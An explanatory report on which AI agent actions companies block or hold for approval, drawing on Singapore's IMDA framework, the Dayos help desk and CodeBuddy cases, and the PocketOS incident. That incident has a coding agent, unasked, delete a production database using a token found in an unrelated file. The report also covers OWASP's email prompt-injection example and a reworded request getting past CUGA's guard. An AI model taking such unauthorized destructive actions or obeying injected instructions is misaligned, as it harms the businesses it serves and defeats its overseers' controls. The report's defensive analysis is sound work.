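# Which AI agent actions to block before enterprise rollout, and what reopens them

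## How an agent's action can be stopped before it runs

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses steps and carries them out through tools, such as functions that search a database, send an email, issue a refund or delete a file. If a chatbot misreads a refund policy, it gives someone a wrong answer, but an agent that makes the same mistake may already have paid out the money. Companies that connect agents to their working systems therefore have to decide before rollout which actions may run at once, which must wait for a person's approval, and which stay blocked until someone has shown that the safeguards work.

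Definitions of an agent vary, but the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, describes agents as generally able to plan, decide and act over several steps towards a user's goal with some independence. The framework distinguishes an agent's action-space, the range of things it can do given its tools and permissions, from its autonomy, which is how far it can decide for itself how to reach the goal. A coding agent that searches and reads any file unaided, but cannot write to one, has a lot of autonomy and a small action-space. Blocking an action shrinks the action-space without necessarily reducing the agent's autonomy.

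### One refund, step by step

Suppose a customer tells an online shop that a $450 order arrived broken, and an AI support agent handles the message. The agent works in a loop, which *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai et al., 2026) divides into perceiving, retrieving, planning, acting and observing. The model receives the customer's message along with the company's instructions and a description of the available tools. It might first request the order record, read the result, and then decide on a refund.

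When an agent decides to issue a refund, it produces a tool call, which is a request with named parameters for another system to do something. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, gives an example in its material on AgentCore, a service for running agents. The call names the tool `RefundTool__process_refund`, with an order ID of 12345 and an amount of 450. At this point the refund is only text, and no money has moved.

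A gate is a check between that proposal and its execution. AWS's gate receives the tool call and a token, which identifies the user behind the request and lists their role and kinds of access. It then compares both with written rules. AWS writes these rules in a language called Cedar. A sample rule in its *Understanding Cedar policies* permits the refund tool only when the user is John and the amount is below $500. Under this rule, John can refund $450 but not $500, and Jane can't refund either amount. The gate doesn't use a language model to compare them, so the same call and token get the same result every time.

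The sample rule covers only the token and the parameters, neither of which contains the state of the customer's account. Only the order system holds the original price, or a record that the shop already refunded order 12345 last Tuesday. Either the gate looks up those facts or the payment system checks them when the request arrives. Zhou and colleagues describe mature agent software as testing each proposal against the current context as well as against permissions.

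If the call passes, the refund runs and the result goes back to the model, which writes to the customer. The gate may instead hold the call until an authorised person accepts or rejects it. It may also block the call, which then cannot run no matter who asks for it. Products use different terms for these outcomes. In describing ACS, a standard for such checks, Microsoft lists the verdicts as allow, warn, deny and escalate.

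The agent's loop continues after a refusal. The model receives the refusal as another observation and can propose something else, such as two $300 refunds instead of one $600 refund. A rule that checks each call separately would allow both.

Whether the gate works depends on where it sits and what happens when the check fails. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, the service intercepts every action that goes through its gateway, outside the agent's own code. The gate can't block calls to a tool that the agent reaches by another route. IMDA recommends denying the action by default when human supervisors are unreachable, or when an agent attempts something that no approval policy covers. For a refund, this means the customer has to wait.

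### Four kinds of action

The refund belongs to one of four kinds of action that a company should consider separately, because each can do different damage.

| Kind | What puts an action in it | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Customer-visible | The result reaches a customer | Sending a reply; publishing a help page |
| Billing | It moves money or changes what someone owes | Charging a card; crediting an account |
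| Destructive | It deletes or overwrites data, or shuts down a service | Dropping a database table; stopping a production server |
| Privileged | It needs administrator-level authority or changes who has access to what | Giving a colleague admin rights; changing a security setting |

Many actions fall under several of these kinds. Deleting a customer's account is destructive because it removes data, privileged because it normally requires an administrator's authority, and customer-visible because the customer can no longer log in. If the account held a credit balance, the deletion is also a billing action. When a company has a separate rule for each kind, the sensible choice is to apply the strictest, since a small credit balance, for example, doesn't show that the data is backed up.

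The kind of action also doesn't determine how dangerous it is. Deleting a scratch file and deleting the customer database are both destructive, but they differ mostly in severity and reversibility (how fully and quickly someone can undo the action and its consequences, and at what cost).

### Five ways to restrict an action

The bluntest restriction is to withhold the tool. If the support agent has no refund function, it can't issue refunds, whatever the model writes. This is harder with general-purpose tools, because an agent that can run arbitrary commands on a server or operate a browser may be able to recreate the removed function. IMDA notes that agents that control a computer and browser can take any action a person could take with the same equipment.

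A company can also leave the tool in place but withhold the credential (the password, key or token) that would authorize the action. If the agent calls the refund function from an account with only read access, the payment system rejects the call. This applies least privilege, the rule that an account gets only the access its task needs. IMDA adds that people should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves.

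Blocking in code suits an agent that needs a tool and its credential for some calls but must not use them for others, as with John's $500 limit. Holding for approval suits calls that a person can judge but no rule can decide in advance. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates both in CUGA, an open-source agent from IBM. A user asks it to "delete every contact in CRM", the company's customer database. A guard recognises the request as forbidden and ends the run before the model receives it. The demonstration then assumes that an attacker has reworded the request to get past the guard, and the model writes code that would delete a database. Before that code runs, CUGA scans it for calls to sensitive tools, finds one and pauses until a person confirms.

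The demonstration is a good argument for putting the check at the tool call, because people can phrase a request in endless ways, while the list of tools that delete things is short. It also shows that a check written in code is not always predictable. CUGA's guard can match requests by similarity of meaning as well as by keyword, and where several such rules match, a language model picks between them. The approval step can be weak too, since an operator can configure CUGA to approve automatically. Even when a person must approve an action, how much the hold helps depends on how carefully that person reviews it. Zhou and colleagues list review after execution among the common forms of human oversight, but a bad refund has already been issued by the time such a review catches it.

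The easiest restriction to add is a standing instruction to the model, such as "never refund more than $500". Of the five, this is the only one that the model can fail to follow. The instruction and the customer's message both reach the model as text, so a convincing claim that a manager has already agreed to a larger refund can lead the model to exceed the limit. Shlomov and colleagues call adherence under such schemes "inherently probabilistic". IMDA warns that people may bypass safeguards in the prompt and that an agent may "forget" them. Microsoft concludes that instruction-following alone should not count as a security boundary, in its writing on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools.

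The other four can also fail when someone leaves an old tool connected, grants too broad a credential, writes the wrong number into a rule, or approves a request without reading it. But a company can find most of those faults by inspecting its own systems and records, without predicting what a model will do with an unfamiliar sentence. Instructions are still useful where nobody can write the rule in code. Code can easily block a message, but it is much worse at telling whether the message promises something the company does not offer. IMDA accepts that model-based safeguards can work best for such risks.

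*LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, from OWASP, a community that publishes open security guidance, describes the risk of giving an agent more power than its job requires. An agent with excessive functionality, permissions or autonomy can take damaging actions when the model's output is unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated. In OWASP's example, an assistant summarises a user's email through a plugin that can also send messages. A malicious incoming email tricks the model into searching the inbox for sensitive information and forwarding it to the attacker. A plugin that can only read mail, a read-only login or a requirement that the user press "send" would each prevent this. OWASP says logging and rate limits can reduce the damage but not prevent it. Excessive agency was sixth on OWASP's 2025 list of risks. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity puts it third in OWASP's (2026) announcement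 of the new edition.

### From drafts to general release

Companies can loosen these restrictions in stages. In the most cautious stage, the agent only reads or only drafts. According to IMDA's case study, agents at Bank of Singapore, OCBC's private bank, go through tax submissions, annual reports and property documents and draft a memo on where a client's wealth came from. Designated staff validate the result, and the agents make no credit or onboarding decisions. Draft-only use also lets a company test an agent at little risk, for example by comparing the refunds it proposed with the refunds staff issued.

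The next stage is a conditional pilot, which limits who can use the agent, what it can do and for how long, under stated conditions. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, did something close to this in October 2025, when it gave its employees two coding assistants, Windsurf and GitHub Copilot's agent mode. It barred connections to MCP servers, which would have given the assistants outside tools, and restricted the assistants to non-critical systems with lower levels of data access. During this phase, GovTech worked on central logging, tested a route to approved MCP servers from an isolated environment, and had testers attack the guardrails.

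GovTech's second phase was just beginning when IMDA published its guidance in May 2026. It extends access to developers in other agencies, and later to vendors and contractors. Approved MCP servers open gradually, starting with the one for the design tool Figma. GovTech is therefore adding users and tools on separate schedules, which makes it easier to trace a new problem to its cause. The published account doesn't include exit criteria, which set in advance the evidence required before a pilot widens, so an outsider cannot tell what result would have kept the second phase from starting.

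General release is permission for ordinary use across the organisation or its customers, but it need not cover every action. A support agent can be in general release for looking up orders and in a pilot for refunds under $50, while account deletion stays blocked.

That last block can be temporary, because it usually rests on a judgement about the safeguards in place at the time. The company may have had no backup that could restore a deleted account, or may not have tested the gate. Once it fixes these problems, the reason for the block may be gone. Time alone is a poor reason to lift the block, because six months in which the agent could not delete anything are no evidence of how it would behave if it could.

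Only a validated control counts, meaning a safeguard that someone has tested under realistic conditions and shown to stop what it should. IMDA advises companies to attempt the disallowed actions in an environment close to production and see whether the restrictions hold. It also advises repeating the tests, because an agent may behave differently on the same input. Tests of the refund gate would include refunds of $499 and $500, an order that the shop has already refunded, another customer's order, a message with planted instructions, and a request made on a day when the approver is away. They should also include legitimate refunds, since a gate that refuses everything would pass all the other tests.

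In one of IMDA's case studies, the consultancy Knovel Engineering tested the limits on data access of an internal agent at the property company City Developments Limited, using seven user accounts and four business domains. The testers logged in with restricted accounts and gradually steered conversations towards forbidden material, such as a hotel's fourth-quarter revenue requested from a property account. They compared the answers with those that authorised accounts received. They also gave the agent partly correct system prompts and tool calls to see whether it would fill in the rest.

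A good benchmark score cannot replace this kind of test. Shlomov and colleagues report that CUGA's policy system raised one model's success rate on 27 customer-care tasks from 75% to 100%, but that rate measures how often the agent finished tasks correctly. A company that wants to unblock deletion needs to know how many forbidden deletions the testers attempted and how many got through. Those counts apply only to the system tested. A new model version or a modified tool can change the result, and IMDA names both as triggers for a fresh review.

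## An IT help desk that kept its riskiest actions closed

Dayos, a Singapore-based company that sells automation software, lets an AI agent handle most of its internal IT help desk requests but blocks it from about a tenth of them: production deployments (putting new code into live systems), security changes and permission changes. IMDA describes the arrangement in version 1.5 of its framework, published in May 2026. Dayos sorted the actions before the agent went live and has said, at least in general terms, what would make it reconsider the blocked ones.

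The agent runs on Hero, Dayos's own product, which replaced ServiceNow, a program many companies use to track IT requests, or tickets. When an employee who is locked out of an account files a ticket, the agent reads it, works out how urgent and complex it is, and either resolves it or passes it to a person.

### Three questions and three tiers

Before launch, Dayos scored every type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo the action, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It used the scores to sort the ticket types into three tiers.

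| Tier | Share of tickets | Dayos's rating | Examples | What the agent may do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60% | Low severity, fully reversible | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | Act once the user confirms, with no engineer involved |
| 2 | 30% | Moderate severity, partially reversible | Chart of accounts updates, integration mapping corrections, diagnosing failed connections between programs | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
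| 3 | 10% | High severity, limited reversibility | Production deployments, security changes, permission modifications | Nothing |

In Tier 1, the agent proposes an action and the user confirms it or pushes back until the ticket is closed. For each action, the agent records its reasoning, including why it classified the ticket as it did and a confidence score. A reviewer audits a sample of these records "biweekly", which probably means every two weeks but could mean twice a week.

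In Tier 2, the agent can investigate a problem and propose a fix, but a qualified engineer has to approve the fix before it runs. If two programs stop exchanging data, for example, the agent checks the logs, queries the connected systems, identifies the probable cause and writes up a fix. Tier 3 actions are blocked for the agent, and engineers still do that work themselves. Tier 3 accounts for only 10% of tickets but likely a larger share of working hours, because a deployment probably takes an engineer much longer than a password reset.

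IMDA's account omits the scores and the rule that combined them, and it's unclear what the question about human review contributed. Engineers can review a production deployment before release, and many companies require this. If feasible review were enough, deployments could have gone in Tier 2. Dayos presumably decided that the possible damage outweighed the feasibility of review.

It is hard to tell how well the tiers work, because Dayos is reporting on its own product and its account includes no audit findings or error rates, such as how many tickets the agent put in the wrong tier. Dayos says it retired ServiceNow in 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licence fees, but that saving would be the same however many mistakes the agent made.

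Other companies might not save as much, either. Dayos' press release about the case, *Singapore IMDA Defines What Qualifies as Agentic AI* (2026), lists the entry-level version of Hero at $60,000 a year. At that price, an outside company with the same ServiceNow bill would keep about half of the saving, assuming the entry-level version could do the job. Dayos also advertises that qualifying Singapore customers can get 30 to 50 percent of their AI project costs back from the government, so it has an interest in the case looking good.

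Even the 60% figure is uncertain. IMDA says 60% of all tickets are Tier 1, but in another press release Dayos claims that the agent now resolves "60% of Tier 1 tickets" autonomously. If both are right, the agent resolves 36% of all tickets (60% of 60%) without an engineer. But someone may have garbled the number in the press release.

### IMDA's factors and approval checkpoints

IMDA treats risk as a function of impact (how bad the result would be) and likelihood. Impact depends partly on how much error the business area can tolerate, since a wrong payment matters more than a poor summary of an internal meeting. Other factors are whether the agent can reach sensitive data or external systems, whether it can change data or only read it, how wide a range of actions it has, and whether someone can easily reverse its changes. An agent can rebook a meeting it scheduled at the wrong time, but it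 is harder to take back an email sent outside the company or a change that triggers a further obligation, such as a contract or a sale.

On likelihood, IMDA expects more errors from an agent that uses its own judgement at every step than from one that follows a set procedure. Errors are also more likely when tasks are complex or several agents interact. An organisation may have less visibility and control over an agent that an outside company supplies or operates. Access to external systems counts towards both impact and likelihood, because an agent can leak data to those systems and attackers can use them to send it malicious instructions.

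Dayos's three questions cover the impact of mistakes reasonably well but leave out their likelihood. Two types of ticket with equally harmless mistakes would get the same score, even if the agent handled one almost perfectly and got the other wrong half the time. This is understandable before launch, when Dayos may have had little data on errors. Once the audits provide that data, a high error rate on one type of ticket would be a good reason to move it to Tier 2.

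IMDA separately lists actions for which companies should consider requiring a person's approval:

- **High-stakes actions**, such as editing sensitive data, making a final decision in healthcare or law, or doing anything that may create legal liability.
- **Irreversible actions**, such as permanently deleting data, sending communications or making payments.
- **Atypical behaviour**, such as opening a database outside the agent's work, or choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median.
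- **User-defined cases**, such as purchases above an amount that the user has chosen.

A company can write rules for payments and deletions in advance, but to spot atypical behaviour it also needs a record of what the agent normally does. Read literally, the list would also require approval for every outgoing email, although IMDA offers these as examples and leaves companies to set the boundaries.

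Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information was firmer in a written answer to Parliament earlier that month, stating that organisations should not allow high-stakes or irreversible actions without human review (MDDI, 2026). The framework remains guidance, but a company that wants to follow it has to decide which actions are irreversible, and Dayos's first tier shows how difficult this can be.

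### Undoing an action and undoing its consequences

Dayos rates password resets and access requests as fully reversible. An administrator can reset a password again or withdraw access in a few clicks, but this doesn't undo what someone did with the access in the meantime. If the agent gives an employee access to the payroll folder on Monday and nobody notices and withdraws it until Friday, the employee has had four days to read and copy colleagues' salaries.

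A password reset has a similar problem when the person asking doesn't own the account. An attacker who persuades the agent to reset a finance manager's password could be reading the manager's email within minutes. A second reset locks the attacker out but can't undo the exposure of any email they have already read.

The same comparison works for the other tiers. The remaining harms below are hypothetical, because Dayos has published no incidents.

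| Action | Dayos's tier | How to undo the action | What may remain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Password reset | 1 | Reset it again | Messages that the wrong person read or sent |
| Access request | 1 | Withdraw the access | Data that someone has already seen or copied |
| Chart of accounts update (the categories in which a company records its money) | 2 | Restore the old categories | Reports that went out with wrong figures |
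| Production deployment | 3 | Return to the previous version | Orders that the faulty version lost |
| Security change | 3 | Restore the old setting | An intruder who got in meanwhile |

Engineers can often reverse Tier 3 actions quickly too, so "limited reversibility" makes most sense if Dayos was counting consequences, such as the lost orders. By that standard, access requests aren't fully reversible either. Dayos seems to have considered consequences when it judged Tier 3, but only the action itself when it judged Tier 1.

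The tiers also overlap, because granting an access request modifies permissions. IMDA's account doesn't explain how they differ. Perhaps Tier 1 covers routine requests, such as adding a designer to the company's design software, while Tier 3 covers changes to what a whole role or department can do. A company that copied the tiers would need to write down where the boundary lies, or the agent would have to guess it from the wording of each ticket.

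IMDA's own factors don't entirely solve this. One factor is access to sensitive data, but it concerns data that the agent itself can reach. An agent that could grant access to the payroll folder without being able to open it would look safe on this factor, yet it could expose every salary in the company. Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, came closer to addressing the problem in October 2026. She told Parliament that limits should reflect how severe the potential harm is and whether anyone could remedy it, according to The Business Times' *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*. Access to the payroll folder is easy to revoke, but the harm from exposing salaries is hard to remedy.

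The best defence of Tier 1 is that Dayos may have kept it narrow. If the agent can grant access only to a fixed list of applications that hold nothing sensitive, and only to staff whose jobs already qualify them, very little can leak. Asking the user to confirm is an easy way to catch misunderstandings, such as a reset for the wrong system. The audits can find recurring mistakes, such as contractors receiving the same access as permanent staff.

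A person handling the fortieth access request of the day may check it no more carefully than the agent would. If engineers had to approve every reset, they might stop reading the requests, which is why IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject actions and how quickly they respond.

This defence depends mostly on the narrow scope, which Dayos hasn't documented publicly. The user's confirmation is weak protection here because it comes from the person who made the request. An employee who wants the payroll folder will confirm the request, and an attacker will confirm the password reset. Confirmation checks whether the agent understood the request, not whether the person is entitled to what they requested.

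The audits can catch mistakes late or miss them. If they happen every two weeks, a mistaken grant of access can stand that long before anyone checks it. If the reviewer reads one record in ten, that audit has a 90% chance of missing a single bad grant. The reviewer also starts from the agent's account of its own reasoning, which IMDA warns may not faithfully explain what the agent did. A better audit would compare that account with the access system's log of who received what access.

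A safer version of Tier 1 would sort access requests by what they open. The agent could grant access to the office floor plans by itself, but a request for the payroll folder would need approval from the folder's owner. Password resets could stay automated if a separate system first checked the person's identity, for example with a code sent to their registered phone, and blocked the reset if the check failed. Deceiving the agent would then not be enough to get into the account.

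### Sorting by tool instead of by task

CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent, can plan, write, test and deploy software. Its default permissions instead depend on the type of tool it tries to use, according to the same IMDA framework.

| Type of tool | Default in CodeBuddy |
| --- | --- |
| Reading files and listing folders | No approval |
| Editing files | Approval, which lasts for that session |
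| Running commands on the computer | Approval, which then stands permanently for the project or command |
| Fetching something from the network | Approval |
| Using external tools through MCP | Rules that allow, ask or deny, plus a trust check the first time a server connects |

Users and organisations can change the defaults for each project. For example, IMDA says looser settings for routine edits may be reasonable for an internal documentation site, but a project with access to production systems or secrets needs stricter ones.

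Sorting by tool has the advantage that each call identifies the tool. Dayos's agent has to infer the type of request from an employee's message, and it can get this wrong. "My dashboard won't load" looks like a routine fault but might need a permission change. Someone could also describe a security change as an ordinary access request, by accident or on purpose. Even when the agent identifies the type correctly, requests for the floor plans and the payroll folder get the same score because both are access requests.

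Dayos claims that access controls on Hero's tools stop unauthorised calls regardless of the agent's reasoning. If so, the agent could misread a deployment request and still be unable to deploy anything. But if the agent uses the same tool for routine access grants and Tier 3 permission changes, the controls would also need to check who is getting access to what.

CodeBuddy's method has the opposite weakness, because the type of tool is a poor guide to what is at stake. Fixing a typo in a help page and changing the formula that calculates customers' bills are both file edits. At the start of a session, the developer has to approve even the typo fix. Once they have approved editing for the session, the formula change can go through without further approval.

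Permanent approvals for commands are riskier. A developer who allows a deletion command for clearing temporary files may also have allowed it for important files, depending on how broadly the approval applies. As a partial safeguard, CodeBuddy asks for approval again when a previously approved command looks suspicious. In IMDA's example, the developer has approved a command that fetches documentation, and a later version also writes an unexpected file. But a previously approved deletion command run on the wrong folder may not look suspicious.

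Letting the agent read files without approval also repeats the problem with access requests, since reading can do harm that nobody can undo. CodeBuddy explains complicated commands in plain language so that people know what they are approving. One example describes a full database backup as "a read-only operation" that won't change the original database. This is accurate, but the command also creates a second copy of all the data. The explanation includes the copy's location, but the user still has to consider who else can open that folder.

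A company can combine the two methods by using the type of tool to decide which calls need a check, then using the details of each call to decide what happens. For an access request, the gate could compare the requested folder with a list of sensitive ones, just as a refund gate compares an amount with a limit. Someone would have to keep the list up to date, and a request for any new folder not yet classified should go to a person by default.

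### What would reopen Tier 3

Dayos considers Tier 3 too risky for autonomous execution "at the current maturity of agentic AI". It says it will reassess specific actions as safeguards such as multi-agent verification and real-time anomaly detection improve and "are validated in real environments". Reassessing one action at a time is sensible, because Dayos could then let the agent deploy changes to an internal dashboard while keeping permission modifications closed. But the published account includes no test, threshold or date, so "validated" could mean a week in production without incident or a thorough attempt to break the safeguard.

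The two examples also look weak for this purpose. In multi-agent verification, one agent checks another's work, but if both use the same model and read the same misleading ticket, they may well make the same mistake. IMDA warns that groups of agents can also fail in ways that tests of each agent alone don't predict. Anomaly detection flags unusual behaviour, but a wrong permission change may look just like the correct ones from earlier in the week.

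IMDA treats monitoring and human review as supplements when limits are less reliable than fixed ones. For permission changes, a fixed limit might be a list of roles the agent can never assign. The checks Dayos envisions could then look for mistakes in how the agent assigns the remaining roles.

MSD, a pharmaceutical company that also appears in the framework, has a clearer condition for giving its agents more agency. It grades them on five levels, and before it enables the higher ones, it is adding a layer at its AI gateway that enforces policy while agents run. MSD would still have to test that layer.

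Dayos also needs another source of evidence for reopening Tier 3 actions, since blocking them produces none. According to IMDA's account, the agent does not touch Tier 3 tickets, which suggests that it doesn't draft solutions for them. The press release is looser and excludes only "autonomous handling". Letting the agent draft Tier 3 changes would be a low-risk way to start gathering evidence.

Dayos could next attack the safeguards in a copy of the production system, although IMDA cautions against giving agents access too early to tools that affect the real world. It could then open one action to a few users and systems, in line with IMDA's advice on gradual rollout.

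A starter kit that IMDA announced on 14 October 2026 helps companies run such tests, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore launches new tool kit to help firms test AI agents*. The kit includes checks on whether agents respect their permissions and whether safeguards work as expected. In the answers that The Business Times reported, Teo had also suggested that greater potential harm could call for independently verifiable evidence that safeguards are effective. Dayos hasn't published such evidence for any tier.

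Dayos could reasonably start with its Tier 1 audits. If reviewers have found that the agent often grants access to the wrong people, Dayos has a strong reason to keep permission modifications closed. A clean record would be encouraging but much less conclusive, because routine requests are easier and few of them come from someone trying to deceive the agent.

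## Deleted databases: PocketOS and Replit

Whether anyone can undo a deletion may depend on how the request is sent. Until late April 2026, customers who deleted a storage volume on the website of Railway, a cloud hosting company, had 48 hours to undo it, but if a program sent the same request directly to Railway's servers, the deletion took effect immediately. An AI agent sent such a request, and PocketOS, a small company that makes software for running car rental businesses, lost its live database for about two days.

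### One call to Railway

The deletion happened on the afternoon of Friday 24 April. Most of what is public about the steps before it comes from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, posted on X the next day. PocketOS was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system that developers use for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume, the storage area that holds a database's files.

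The agent needed a token to delete the volume, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains. The agent then ran one command, which sent Railway the token, the name of the operation (`volumeDelete`) and the volume's ID. Nothing in the command showed that the volume belonged to production, the live system. Railway's server accepted the token and deleted the volume. This took nine seconds, according to Crane.

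Deleting the volume also deleted its backups, and the newest copy that PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to pick up cars from rental companies that no longer had their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those companies reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails. Within a day of the deletion, the payment company Stripe was still billing some newer customers who had no account in the restored database.

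When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it wrote what he calls a confession. It wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it hadn't checked whether the two environments shared the volume ID. This explanation is plausible, but it is weaker evidence than the command itself, as with the reasoning that Dayos's agent records.

### What Railway recovered, and when

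Reports of the outcome differ, partly because several rely on Crane's first post. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the organisation's incident monitor, lists "significant data loss". According to PC Gamer's *Here we go again*, Railway recovered "a more recent backup", which does not establish whether any data was still missing.

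In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's developer relations engineer, Mahmoud Abdelwahab, writes that the company recovered the database and that PocketOS has "all their data". He doesn't say when. Mason Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, a report for ABC News, writes that Crane announced the recovery on Sunday, about two days after the deletion. Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both say it took 30 minutes once Cooper got involved.

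| Question | Crane, the day after | Railway, later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did Railway ask for confirmation? | No | No, and the 48-hour delay existed only on its website |
| Could PocketOS have used a narrower token? | No, every token has full power | Yes, but the process for creating one didn't make this obvious |
| What happened to the backups? | Railway kept them in the volume and deleted them with it | They looked unavailable in the interface, and Railway also keeps offsite copies |
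| Was the data lost? | Three months of it, with no answer about recovery | No, Railway recovered all of it |

Railway keeps the offsite copies as "disaster backups" in case of events such as a hardware failure or a natural disaster. Abdelwahab implies that Railway restored PocketOS's data from these, but he doesn't explicitly say which copy it used.

The 30 minutes of work came after two days of waiting, although Crane had alerted Cooper and Abdelwahab on X within ten minutes of the deletion. Cooper replied that this "1000% shouldn't be possible", but at least one of his employees knew that it was. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee, sam-a, tells another customer whose volume was deleted on 13 April that deletion through the API (the interface for programs) is immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window covers only the website.

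A company deciding what to block should have rated this deletion as irreversible, even though Railway did reverse it. PocketOS had no promise of a recovery, could not start one itself and did not know how long one would take.

### What each safeguard would have needed to do

The agent's instructions were the weakest protection. It quoted a rule against running "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user requested them. Git tracks versions of code, and this deletion was a web request to Railway, so the rule didn't literally cover it. The agent could evidently extend the rule to a new case, but it only did so after the deletion, when it wrote that deleting a volume was far worse than the git commands in the rule.

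An instruction can prevent a deletion only if its writer foresees the case or the model generalises to it, and the model then complies at the right moment. Crane concludes that system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives, are "advisory, not enforcing". Sergei Zhitinsky, founder of Git in Sky, likewise argues in РИАМО's *ИИ-агенты навредили компаниям в 188 случаях без взлома*, a Russian news report on damage by agents, that if an agent has the right to delete, a ban that exists only in its conversation restricts nothing technically. If Railway's server had rejected the token, PocketOS would have kept its volume regardless of what the model had concluded about its rules.

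Instructions are still worth writing because they can make bad actions rarer. But they aren't enough to justify unblocking deletion, since even one failure in ten thousand tasks could destroy a company's database.

Cursor could have stopped the command on the developer's computer. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation as describing guardrails that can stop commands "that could alter or destroy production environments". The agent sent the deletion as a web request using `curl`, a standard program that developers use for many harmless purposes. A filter for file-deletion commands would have missed it, so a guardrail would have had to recognise the deletion inside the request. Cursor could instead have paused every command that contacts an outside server, though this would have caused many interruptions. Or PocketOS could have run the agent in an isolated environment that didn't contain the token.

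It's unclear whether Cursor's guardrail failed, was switched off or never applied to such commands. Crane doesn't describe PocketOS's approval settings, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) found no statement from Cursor or Anthropic. Crane does note that in December 2025 a member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug in the mode meant to stop the agent from acting until the user approves a plan.

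A narrower token might have prevented the deletion, depending on its scope. According to Abdelwahab, Railway has tokens for a whole account, one workspace or one project, and a project token can be limited to a single environment. PocketOS's token covered the whole account. A token limited to staging would have protected the production volume. But PocketOS had made this token to manage domains, and a company's customer-facing domains normally point to production, so it may have needed a production token, which might have allowed the same deletion.

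PocketOS needed a token that could only change domains. Abdelwahab mentions detailed permissions only for third-party apps that act on a user's behalf, and none of the three tokens he describes is limited to particular operations. Crane was wrong that Railway had no narrower tokens, but he seems to have been right that it had none for this job.

Railway's server was the last place the request could have been stopped. Crane wants vendors to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete. His suggestions include typing the volume's name and confirming by text message or email. Typing the name is a good way to catch a distracted person's mistake, but an agent can look up the name and send it with the request. A text message works better if the agent can't read the phone's messages.

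Backups could have made the deletion much less serious, though they couldn't have prevented it. They would have had to be recent, stored outside the volume, and out of reach of the token that deleted the volume. PocketOS would also have needed to restore them without waiting for Railway's chief executive.

### A delay instead of an approval

Railway now delays deletions requested through the API by 48 hours, as it already did for those made on the website, and the owner can cancel in the meantime. In an earlier post about this feature, Abdelwahab shows simplified code that treats delayed deletion as the default, calculates when to delete the volume and marks it accordingly. In shawn-gay's *Postgres DB Recovery* (2026), a forum thread from May, a customer who deleted the wrong volume learns that a link in his email will restore it within 48 hours.

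This makes the deletion reversible, but an agent with the same token could still order the deletion of the same volume without anyone's approval. Requiring approval would disrupt the scripts that many companies use to create and remove servers automatically. Abdelwahab notes that these scripts rely on Railway carrying out a request once it has checked the token. They can't answer a text message asking for approval, but a delay doesn't usually interfere with them.

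The 48-hour delay would have worked well for PocketOS, because Crane knew about the deletion within minutes and could probably have restored the volume before the rental counters opened on Saturday. It works much less well for data that people don't check daily. If an agent deletes an archive at six on a Friday evening, the 48 hours run out on Sunday evening, before most people are back at work. Someone has to receive the warning, understand it and know what to do. A company can check this by having its agent delete a volume in a test project on a Friday and seeing whether the person on call restores it.

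Abdelwahab writes that "this issue can't happen moving forward", which is fair for deleting a volume through the API. He is less convincing when he says that Railway's MCP server makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. The server gives agents a fixed set of tools and short-lived tokens for the projects a user selects, but an agent can still misuse a permitted tool. An agent that can also run commands can bypass the server and use any old token it finds on the computer. PocketOS's agent sent its request directly to the API.

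### Deletions that a delay doesn't cover

A delay works when Railway can keep whatever was deleted for a while, which it can't do if the agent empties the database but leaves the volume in place. In docrocket-mad's *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer lost the bookings, customer details and financial records of a children's education business this way. The command in the title removes a whole section of a database and everything that depends on it. The customer doesn't say whether an agent ran it.

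After reading about PocketOS, docrocket-mad asked for the same rescue. Another participant, whose name and role the thread doesn't show, replied that PocketOS had lost a volume, whereas docrocket-mad's volume was intact and the database had carried out a valid command. The participant added that Railway couldn't roll back individual commands unless the customer had made backups. Docrocket-mad accepted this and tried to reconstruct the data from the database's log of changes.

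Overwriting has the same problem. If an agent sets every rental price to zero, the database still has all its rows, so Railway has no deletion to hold back. An ordinary backup can restore the prices, but a company that restores yesterday's copy loses today's bookings. According to its documentation, Railway can back up a volume daily, weekly or monthly and keeps the copies for 6, 27 or 89 days respectively. If nobody notices the error for three months, even the monthly copies from before it are gone.

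Point-in-time recovery narrows the gap by combining a backup with a record of later changes, so that someone can rebuild the database as it was a minute before the mistake. Railway's *Changelog #0308* (2026) announced it in September as an early-access feature for MySQL, a widely used type of database. Restoring the earlier version still discards valid bookings made between the mistake and its discovery, unless someone re-enters them.

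Some destructive actions happen where a hosting company can't delay them. Crane mentions a Cursor user who reportedly watched an agent delete a dissertation, personal files and the operating system from their own computer. When an agent shuts down a service, somebody can restart it in minutes, but the company can't get back the customers who gave up in the meantime.

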